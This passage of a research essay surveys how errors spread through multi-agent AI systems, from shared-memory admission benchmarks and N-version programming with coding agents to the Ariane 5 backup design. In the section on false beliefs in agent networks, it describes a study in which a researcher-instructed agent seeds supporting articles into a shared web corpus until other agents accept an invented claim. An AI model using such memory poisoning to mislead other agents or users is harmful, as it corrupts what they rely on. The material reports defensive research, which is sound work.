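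Rodriques and Hinks often run Kosmos several times on the same objective to explore different lines of research. If each run builds its own world model, this also limits how far a mistaken summary can spread. The runs still share a dataset and language models, and two runs may reach different discoveries without either being wrong.

An outside evaluation found mixed results. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, reanalysed three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation and compared its chosen genes with genes picked at random:

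- **Not supported:** Kosmos proposed that five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation through p53, a protein involved in the reaction to DNA damage. The data covered only four cell lines, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong.
- **Partly supported:** Kosmos named two genes as predictors of the response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. One, *CDO1*, had a correlation that only 0.39% of random genes matched. The other did no better than chance.
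- **Uncertain:** A 12-gene score for the return of prostate cancer ranked 248 patients better than about 98% of random scores did, but the size of its effect was unremarkable.

Even the *CDO1* result needs a test on new data. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same datasets as Kosmos, and if Kosmos chose the gene because its correlation was high in those datasets, the gene would beat most random genes anyway. Their study also tested only the final claims, so it cannot show whether the world model contributed to the failures.

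Another AI research system, OpenScientist, passed a test of this kind. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system built a model to predict survival from blood proteins, and that the model worked on a group of people whose data had been hidden from it.

Outside experts can also correct how people present a system's results. CosmoEvolve is a virtual laboratory in which a supervising agent and several "student" agents coordinate through a shared lab state. It analysed maps from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and suggested which scales of detail suited comparisons between channels. Xu and Borrett (2026), in *Beyond AI as Assistants*, urge great caution about these suggestions because the telescope team's far more thorough analysis supports using much finer detail. They thank people from the telescope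 project for pointing out that the first version of their paper framed the results badly.

Edison has since redesigned Kosmos. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, May 2026) describes a persistent agent that writes its own code, maintains the world model and calls on other agents when needed. Scientists can now give feedback while it works, so they may be able to correct a bad summary before it affects more tasks. The agents also share a filesystem, which could let them consult full results as well as summaries. But a badly joined table saved there could mislead every agent that used it. White and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the new design.

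## A false entry in a shared memory: an experiment with six agents

The published results on Kosmos cannot show what happens after a false statement enters its world model. To find out, researchers must know in advance which statements are false and record which agents read them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Their Correlated Promotion Benchmark compares admission policies, which are rules for deciding which claims from a team of agents may enter the team's shared store.

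### How claims reached the store

Six agents worked for six rounds, and the researchers gave some of them short documents on an invented topic. In each round, an agent read its new documents and the entries already in the store, then proposed claims and listed the documents and entries each one was based on. The admission policy determined which claims entered the store, and from the next round on, every agent could read the admitted claims. The store logged all writes and reads. Finally, a separate agent, the consumer, answered a question using only the store.

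Because the topics were fictional, no model could know the answers from its training. The researchers also wrote the documents themselves, so they knew which ones were copies.

In one scenario, the question is who heads the board of Croften county. In round 2, one agent receives a web page naming Petra Kyle and another receives a web page naming Maro Dain. In round 4, a third agent receives an official register document that confirms Kyle, the correct answer. The main policies handle this case differently:

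- **Share everything** admits every claim, so both names enter the store.
- **Majority vote** looks at the documents a claim cites. It admits a claim if at least one document supports it and nothing in view contradicts it. Each agent cites only the page it received, so both names usually enter.
- **Independence vote** merges documents with nearly identical wording and then requires two separate ones in support. Each agent cites one document, so neither name enters, even after round 4.
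- **AI judge** means that a language model reads the claim, its documents and the existing entries, and then decides. Some models admitted both names in cases like this and others were stricter.
- **Source-type rule** admits a claim if a recent document of an authoritative type supports it and nothing contradicts it. Only Kyle enters, in round 4.

Li and colleagues ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and three small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The same model played the six agents, the consumer and the judge.

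### What each policy let through

The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four models. The last column includes only scenarios that had a true answer to find.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Consumer gave the false answer | Consumer gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
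| AI judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The majority vote gave almost no protection. With Llama, it rejected 89% of false claims, yet the consumer still gave the false answer 45% of the time, compared with 47% when every claim was admitted. Llama's agents repeated the same false claims many times. The vote rejected most of the copies, but one admitted copy was enough to mislead the consumer.

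The AI judges differed in how strict they were rather than in how well they told true claims from false ones. Qwen admitted every claim, Claude admitted 47% of false claims and 44% of true ones, and Llama admitted about a third of each.

The independence vote kept out most false claims but an even larger share of the true ones. With each model, it admitted only ten true claims, all from scenarios in which a single agent had received two independent documents. When two agents held one document each, as in the Croften case, the policy never combined their evidence. A policy that pooled the documents behind matching claims might avoid this problem, so the result is not evidence against counting independent sources in general.

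The source-type rule did best, at 6–9%. All the false claims it admitted came from ten scenarios in which the researchers had labelled a false document as authoritative. The figure therefore depends mainly on how many such scenarios they included. In one group of scenarios the rule admitted nothing, so the consumer never found the true answer.

Li and colleagues also tried parts of two published memory systems. Mem0 merges new claims into similar existing ones. This removed a lot of repetition, mostly by merging false claims into false entries already in the store, so the consumer made errors about as often as before. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and with nearby entries. It rejected none of the false claims from Qwen and Claude agents, because a document supported each one, but it held back a third of the true claims from Claude agents.

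Better policies may be possible. In a second part of the study, the researchers scored policies on 400 fixed cases built from public fact-checking data. Two simple trained classifiers chose the correct action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule. However, an action counted as correct if it agreed with a formula that required two independent sources, so the classifiers may have learned the formula rather than how to recognise truth.

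### One false entry, with and without a rival

For 553 of the final questions, the store held a single false entry on the topic and no true one. The consumer repeated the false answer to these questions 97–99% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5, by far the strongest of the four models, did so 97% of the time.

This result was likely because the consumer's instructions described the entries as vetted and barred it from using anything else. The topics were fictional, so it also had no knowledge of its own to check the entries against. When the store was empty, it answered "unknown" every time. The result therefore shows what happens when an agent treats the store as settled, not how readily a model believes things in general.

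In another 160 questions, the store held one false entry and at least one true one. The share of answers giving only the false value fell to 15%. A further 29% gave both values, which would at least alert a person reading the answer. Qwen mentioned the false value in 60% of its answers, compared with 16% for Claude. True entries gave less protection as the number of false entries grew. With three or more false entries beside a true one, the consumer gave only the false value in 42% of cases, though there were only 24 such cases.

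All of these questions came from scenarios like the Croften one, in which official confirmation arrives two rounds after the conflict. The register document in that scenario begins "Local records confirm", and an agent may well copy that wording into the store. The consumer may have preferred the true entry because it sounded official, so we can't tell how much the disagreement alone would have helped.

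### Copies, new wording and false labels

Some scenarios tested whether a policy could recognise a copy. One agent received a false document together with a second document derived from it. The second was a word-for-word copy, a reworded copy, or a reworded copy that the researchers labelled as an official register document. The table shows how often the consumer then gave the false answer, averaged over the models.

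| Policy | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| AI judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independence vote | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type rule | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Independence vote with known lineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The independence vote recognises copies by their wording, so it does not catch a paraphrase. The source-type rule checks how documents are labelled, not whether they are copies. It rejected the first two because both documents were ordinary web pages, and it failed as soon as one of them carried the right label.

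For the last row, the researchers gave the independence vote perfect information about which documents were copies, which no real policy could have with certainty. They tested this version only with Qwen and Claude. The vote rejected every copy, whether the claim was true or false. When two documents supported a claim independently, it admitted the claim 95% of the time if it was false and 90% if it was true. Perfect lineage information shows that two sources are separate, but both can still be wrong.

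Lineage can still be useful. For each model, the researchers wrote equal numbers of true and false claims with independent support, but in practice two independent sources seldom make the same mistake. Suppose that sources answer a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, as in the earlier example with five agents. If two independent sources agree, they are both wrong about 0.3% of the time. A source and its copy always agree, and are wrong 5% of the time. Knowing the lineage would help distinguish these two cases, but the benchmark was not built to measure that benefit.

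A store would often have to learn a claim's lineage from the agents themselves. Li and colleagues told their agents to declare any entry that a claim relied on, but the Llama agents restated false claims hundreds of times without naming a document or an entry. This is a problem for systems such as MemTX, which rely on the writer of a claim to declare what the claim derives from.

### Where the false entries came from

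An agent that reads a false entry may repeat it, and the repetition may then persuade other agents. To measure this loop, Li and colleagues reran the share-everything policy on 60 scenarios without letting the six agents read the store, though the consumer still could.

| | Claude, reading the store | Claude, not reading it | Qwen, reading the store | Qwen, not reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per scenario | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
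| False entries written in total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Consumer gave the false answer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

When Claude's agents could not read the store, they made only a quarter as many proposals, but almost all the false entries remained because the errors had come from the documents. Reading the store mainly led the agents to produce more statements that agreed with one another. These statements do not increase the effective number of votes because they are not based on new evidence.

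However, this test used a policy that admits a claim the first time any agent makes it, so later agreement could not affect which claims were admitted. A policy that counts supporters might admit a false claim because agents had repeated it, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test correction. The store allowed entries to be contested or replaced, but none of the policies used this option, and all 1,695 false entries admitted during the whole study stayed in place.

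### False beliefs shared by a whole group

Other researchers have studied how agents come to share a false belief when they can argue with each other and reject what they read. They borrow the term "Mandela effect", which describes many people sharing a false memory, such as that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a network and instructed one to promote a false claim, for example that a pop group had added a member who does not exist. All six exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared collection of web pages. The promoter kept adding articles to this collection, and an agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it.

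When the researchers asked the models directly about the 540 claims, the models accepted 0% to 9% of them. After ten rounds in the network, average acceptance ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for Qwen3-32B, with Claude Opus 5 at 40%. Opus 5's 40% is far below the 97% rate at which it repeated a false entry in the first experiment, probably because the agents here were free to reject the claim and use their own knowledge.

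Agents picked up the false claim mainly from the shared pages. With Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 85% when agents could only search the pages, 28% when they could only exchange messages, and 84% when they had everything. Acceptance also stayed high when agents who believed the claim published nothing. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the original false documents matter more than the repetition.

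At round 5, the researchers removed the promoter in some runs but left its articles in place. Acceptance five rounds later had changed by less than one percentage point. Corrections helped more than warnings:

| Measure (Qwen3-8B) | Acceptance of false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Reminding agents to think independently | 80% |
| Labelling the original, accurate pages as official | 83% |
| Adding articles that refute the claim | 57% |
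| Sending a correction to every agent | 28% |

The official labels probably did little because the accurate pages never mentioned the invented person or product. An agent that searched for either found only articles supporting the claim, much like a consumer that finds one uncontested entry. The refutation articles let searches find opposing evidence, but they came after the claim had spread and had to compete with articles and private memories that already supported it.

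Summarising a conversation into a memory can weaken or strengthen the false beliefs an agent takes from it, depending on the model. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, had groups of agents argue for a wrong answer and then questioned another agent, either immediately or after it had summarised the conversation into a memory. Of the answers GPT-5 had originally got right, 27% became wrong when it was questioned immediately and 3% when it worked from the summary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 62% to 85%.

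Xu and colleagues also trained models to resist group pressure, and found a drawback similar to that of a strict admission policy. A Llama model trained only on examples of resisting became so dismissive that it abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the rest of the group was right. Adding examples in which the group gave good advice reduced this to 1.1% and kept most of the resistance.

### Passing on a habit

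A shared memory can also hold examples of past work, which could spread a habit rather than a false fact. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested this with an evaluator that preferred long answers. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and the evaluator picked one to store in a memory. A second agent then answered new questions using that memory. Liu compared these answers with those the second agent gave using a memory selected by a neutral evaluator, and measured the distance between the two sets of scores. A distance of zero means which memory the agent used made no difference.

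For an older model, DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.2, so the preference for length had spread. The distance fell to 2.0 when a language model summarised the memories first, presumably because summaries are shorter. It was zero for the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Liu tried the same with an evaluator that preferred phrases such as "studies show". One early run suggested that this preference spread too, but 15 controlled runs showed no effect. This doesn't prove that memories can't carry the preference, since the evaluator may have put little of it into the memory. Liu reports that in some preliminary runs the evaluator gave all the candidate answers similar scores, however many such phrases they used.

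The effect on length is weak evidence, because it appeared in one model over three runs, and the answers the biased evaluator chose averaged only eight words longer (298 against 290). Copying the style of old answers also seems to be a weakness that newer models can avoid. But a store exists to supply facts, so there is no obvious reason why a better model would stop relying on them.

### Whether to keep disagreements

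A false entry did the most harm when nothing in the store contradicted it, which raises the question of whether a store should settle disagreements at all. The argument for settling them is that a shared store exists to keep agents from acting on conflicting claims. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* points out that an agent that reads both claims has no principled way to choose between them.

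Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense through a large collection of hand-checked facts and rules, took a different approach. Its builders divided the collection into microtheories, which Ramanathan Guha and Douglas Lenat described in the 1990s, and did not require the whole to be consistent. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024), which describes a later system organised in the same way, defines a microtheory as a bundle of statements that are logically consistent and belong in the same context. Consistency is local to a context, as *Model of models* (2023) puts it, so two incompatible models of physics can sit in separate microtheories, and the system can query either without running into a contradiction.

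Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that this is useful because some statements are true in one group's belief system but not in another's, and some are true only for a time, such as those about who is king of Sweden. They also want an AI system to keep the arguments for and against each possible answer and the source of every fact it uses.

In the Croften case, a store organised this way would have one context for each web page and another for the county register. "Dain heads the board" would be true only in the second page's context. An agent could query the register's context alone, or query every context and see that the answers differ. *A Brief History of Context* (2009) describes contexts as partial views of the same world, linked by "bridge rules" that let a fact in one support a conclusion in another.

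Microtheories still leave a risk of shared error because specific contexts inherit statements from more general ones. A false statement near the top of the hierarchy reaches everything below it. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* warns that general microtheories must contain only facts that belong in every context that inherits them. The contexts also don't show which answer is right. If two agents each pick the context they prefer, they will contradict each other just as they would without a shared store.

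MemClaw, a commercial memory service for teams of agents, resolves conflicts in favor of the newer statement. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a paper by its makers, reports their test of the service on 200 pairs of conflicting statements. In all 90 pairs where both statements got into the store, the newer one replaced the older one, which the service kept but marked as outdated. This works for facts that change, such as a delivery address, but as in the office example, a wrong claim replaces a correct one if it arrives last.

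In many of the other pairs, the conflict never reached this step because MemClaw first rejects any statement that closely resembles an existing one, as "the server is in Paris" resembles "the server is in Rome". This check rejected 206 of the 400 statements, partly because the test used repetitive wording. When it rejects the newer of two conflicting statements, the older one stays current and the store has no record of the conflict. The makers recommend checking for contradictions before removing duplicates.

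MemClaw did preserve lineage well. It reconstructed all 50 four-step chains that its makers stored, with the correct writer at each step. However, the test program had supplied the links between the steps, and Li and colleagues' agents often failed to supply such links themselves.

In August 2026, Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, which lets a team's agents share past conversations, procedures, documents and maps of a codebase. Kerner (2026) reports in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that its documentation covers who may read each item and which version is valid, but describes no way to correct a wrong fact that other agents have already used, or to decide between two agents' conflicting memories.

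A store can combine the two approaches by marking one claim as current and keeping its rivals, as Zhou and colleagues' system does. But the rivals are useful only if agents see them. An agent that receives only the current entry is in the same position as the consumer with one uncontested answer, so the store would have to return the rival claims along with the current one.

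## Programs written from one specification: the Knight–Leveson experiment and its 2026 repetition

Agents with a shared store can mislead one another through what they write in it. If programmers who never communicate still make the same mistakes, the cause must be something else, such as the task itself. N-version programming is a good test of this because several teams separately write a program to the same specification, the document that states what the program must do. A computer then runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the 1970s to make software more reliable.

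If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, a majority of them fails on only about three inputs in a million. Avizienis hoped this would let developers combine versions that nobody had thoroughly tested, cutting both costs and failures. Someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

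*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether programs written from one specification fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. Each program reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

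The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same fault from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed on an input if it got any output wrong or crashed.

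The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. However, two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed on two of the tests. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

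About half of the faults found were in two or more programs. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The angle is 0° if that point is at an end of the line and 180° if it is between the other two, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding.

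The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so contact between students is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson attributed the two faults above to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic. They did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten before the students began because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it.

Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that, on average, a single program failed 702 times in the million tests and a majority vote of three programs failed about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. Knight and Leveson therefore concluded only that developers can't calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independence, not that the method is useless. They also limited this conclusion to the problem they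 had studied.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment over the next few years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in their 1990 paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection was that the students had followed no required software development method and that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment. The programs also failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates had been reported. Another study had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that make programs fail together, perhaps because test writers overlook the same things as programmers.

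The critics also reported a different result from a flight-control experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six teams had removed 82 faults from their programs before acceptance and only one pair of these faults was identical. But a count of identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail on the same input, because Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on one input. The UCLA researchers had not tested whether their programs failed independently. A NASA group that included one of the critics did run such a test, with 20 programs, and also rejected independence.

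The reply is convincing about independence, but it leaves open whether a stricter method would produce fewer common faults. Later evidence suggests that a stricter method can. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell that managed the teams more closely and tested the programs much more. After the final acceptance test, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. This mostly shows the value of better programs, though, since one program picked at random would usually have been enough on its own.

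Bishop also says the missile-defence task may exaggerate how often programs fail together. Many of its conditions test whether any set of points meets some criterion. A program that misjudges one set still gives the right answer if another set meets it, which masks the error. Errors show only on inputs without this masking, and these tend to be the same inputs for every program, so Bishop calls the task something of a worst case. But common failures also limited the benefit of voting in tasks with little masking. In the NASA experiment, a majority vote of three programs still failed, on average, about a quarter as often as a single program.

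### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if the programmers have no contact and the specification is perfect. They consider all the programs that people might write for a task. The difficulty of an input is the share of these programs that would fail on it.

Suppose that an input has difficulty d. Two separately written programs then both fail on it with probability d × d. For a randomly chosen input, the chance that both fail is the average of d² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

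chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The average difficulty is also the failure rate of an average program, so its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance of difficulty is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programs written without any contact should therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

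For example, suppose that 1% of inputs each cause 10% of programs to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. An average program fails on 0.01 × 0.10, or one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. A majority vote of three programs fails on 280 inputs per million, compared with 1,000 for one program and about three for the same vote if failures were independent.

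The correlation between two programs' failures in this example is only about 0.1, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, three programs count as 2.5 independent ones. Yet the majority fails more than 90 times as often as it would if failures were independent. When errors are rare, a low correlation can still remove most of the benefit of voting. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a related reason that a single correlation figure could describe the problem, since the chance of a common error varies from one input to another.

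They also calculated how many programs a very reliable system would need. In their example, an average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and the target for the system is less than one failure in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under their model the system needs 17.

Some inputs may cause more than half of all programs to fail. On these inputs, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely, just as adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely when the evidence is misleading. If such inputs are common enough, a vote among many programs can be wrong more often than a single program.

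### Methods that fail on different inputs

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or testing procedures. An input may be hard for people using method A but easy for people using method B, so each method has its own difficulty for every input. The formula becomes

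chance that both fail = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the earlier example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard for each method, and that each hard input causes 10% of the programs written with that method to fail. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, two programs, one from each method, fail together on 100 inputs per million. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the rate is 50 per million, and if they share none, the programs never fail together. Independent programs would fail together on one input per million, and the methods could share only 1% of their hard inputs to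 match that rate. Using different methods can therefore greatly reduce joint failures and still leave failures far from independent.

There is little evidence that developers can deliberately make programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the correlation between the difficulties was positive in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment. It was negative in another data set, but researchers had planted some of the faults in that set. Bishop describes an exception in programs for a nuclear reactor. Some faults in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while faults in the matching part of another could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two were never wrong together.

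If programs written by method B tend to fail on different inputs from those written by method A, but fail much more often overall, a pair with one program from each method may be less reliable than two from A. Choosing a method therefore partly means weighing different errors against fewer errors, as it did when Krogh and Vedelsby trained networks on different subsets of the data.

The same formula applies when one AI model writes code and another checks it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) replaces the two difficulties with the chance that the writer makes an error and the chance that the checker misses it. To measure how closely these chances are related, Ghanem suggests comparing how often the checker misses the writer's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources. If it misses the writer's errors more often, the two models share blind spots.

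Developers usually can't measure the difficulty of every input, so they have to test the complete system. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a system must pass about 4,600 tests without a failure before one can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. By the same reasoning, one in a million requires about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

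### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, so few projects outside safety-critical industries used the method. AI agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The tools ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust.

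This gave 69 combinations of tool, model and language. All received the original specification, and 48 produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, 5 produced programs that crashed immediately, and 4 produced programs that gave wrong outputs.

| Results over one million tests | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
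| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but majority votes among three of the agents' programs failed more than three times as often as votes among three of the students'. The two experiments generated their test inputs separately, so the counts are not strictly comparable. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, so the lower failure rate of the agents' individual programs may have more to do with the students than with AI.

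Majorities did worse in 2026 because the agents' failures were highly concentrated. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A majority vote among three programs fails on all 419 if at least two of the three are from those 18. This is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three, and these groups account for almost all of the average of 131 failures per group.

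Ron and colleagues see the drop in average failures from 387 to 131 as strong evidence that voting is useful. They also report that 11,844 groups of three (68%) had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. But much of the drop comes from outvoting the one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, voting lowers the average only from about 173 to 123. Protection against one very bad program is still useful, since developers may not know in advance which program is bad.

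Larger voting groups would have reduced errors, but slowly. The shared fault affects 38% of single programs, the majority vote in 31% of groups of three, and the majority vote in 19% of groups of nine. A vote among all 48 programs would have been right on every test, because more than half of them never failed.

Varying the tool or the language did not prevent the shared failures. Among the Rust programs alone, two or more programs would have failed together on about five tests if they had failed independently, but they did so on 419. Programs written by different tools often failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex was an exception, since none of its 11 admitted programs failed. In hindsight, any one of them would have been more reliable than the average majority vote of three programs.

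### A mistake about circles

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Clearer wording can remove an ambiguity but may not make a hard problem easier.

Almost all the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the radius of the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. The circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) also contains them. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

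The specification states the problem correctly here, so this looks like a mistake in geometry rather than an error in the shared document. It accounts for 419 of the 429 tests on which two or more programs failed. In the earlier example of five agents, it would count as a shared misreading. Models from several companies made the same mistake, so model diversity did not prevent it.

Ron and colleagues also found a real ambiguity. Two other conditions compare an angle with a limit, but the specification doesn't define which of two equivalent angles to use. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a supplied function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the choice changed the answer in borderline cases. This ambiguity can explain at most ten of the 429 shared failures.

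Errors in the specification mattered more in some older experiments. Bishop describes one at the German research centre KFK in which three teams wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor. Faults related to the specification made up only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another reactor experiment, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, every fault that remained when the researchers compared the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults each appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two appeared in two programs.

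Those differences helped to expose the faults, and a shared store with one agreed interpretation would have removed the differences.

### Stopping when programs disagree

A vote discards the minority's answer, which may be the only sign of an error. In 4,590 (85%) of the 5,406 groups that failed because of the circle mistake, the third program gave the right answer and was outvoted. A system that raised an alarm at every disagreement would have caught the error in these groups and missed it only where all three programs had the same fault.

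Two programs can be enough for this purpose. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. About 14% of all possible pairs of the agents' programs shared the circle fault, so such a system would have missed it less than half as often as a vote among three. Turning the signals red works because stopping a train is usually safe. Where stopping is dangerous, as in some flight computers, the system needs a way to continue when its programs disagree.

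### Correct programs that disagree

Raising an alarm at every disagreement also produces false alarms. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, show that some of these are unavoidable. Computers store many numbers with limited precision, so two correct programs may get slightly different results for the same calculation. If each program then compares its result with a limit, the two may reach different decisions.

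Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures, and two programs add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 to check whether the total is more than 100. One program adds the numbers in that order, rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition, and answers no. The other adds the small numbers first to get 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101 and answers yes. Real computers keep many more figures, but the programs can still disagree whenever a result is close enough to the limit.

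Treating nearly equal numbers as equal only moves the point at which the programs disagree. If they ignore differences of up to 1, both now answer no when the limit is 100. But if the limit were 99, a total of 100 would count as equal to it and a total of 101 would count as more, so the programs would disagree again.

If an output depends on only one such decision, at least two of the three programs will agree, so there is still a majority. But an output may depend on several. With two borderline decisions, three correct programs could answer yes/yes, yes/no and no/yes. No two outputs match, so the vote fails even though no program has a fault.

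Developers can reduce these disagreements by making the programs more alike. Knight and Leveson gave every student the same comparison function because harmless rounding differences in an earlier experiment had looked like failures. The UCLA flight-control project went much further. According to Knight and Leveson, its specification prescribed the algorithms for basic operations and required the programs to compare intermediate results in a fixed order. If one program failed, the system could replace that program's internal values with values from the others.

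That repair worked only if the programs kept the same set of internal values. Some programmers had added variables that the system could neither check nor correct, and these led to a disagreement between the programs. The project's researchers concluded that programmers should not add such variables. The rule made the programs easier to keep consistent but left less room for them to work differently. Knight and Leveson argue that the UCLA designs were practically identical. If so, comparing the programs was unlikely to reveal a mistake in the design.

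## Spacecraft computers: identical backups on Ariane 5, a different backup on the Space Shuttle

A railway can stop its trains when two programs disagree, but a rocket in flight needs constant guidance. Designers therefore add spare computers and have to decide whether to give them the same software as the computers they back up. An identical spare can take over smoothly, but it has the same software faults. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket had an identical spare for its guidance unit on its first flight, in June 1996. NASA's Space Shuttle, which first flew in April 1981, had four computers with identical software and a fifth with different software.

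### One overflow in two units

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measured how the rocket was moving and which way it pointed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the active unit sent its measurements to the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. The standby unit ran at the same time, with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby.

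The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket. One part of it aligned the unit's sensors before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let an Ariane 4 countdown that stopped in its last seconds resume without a new alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the developers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

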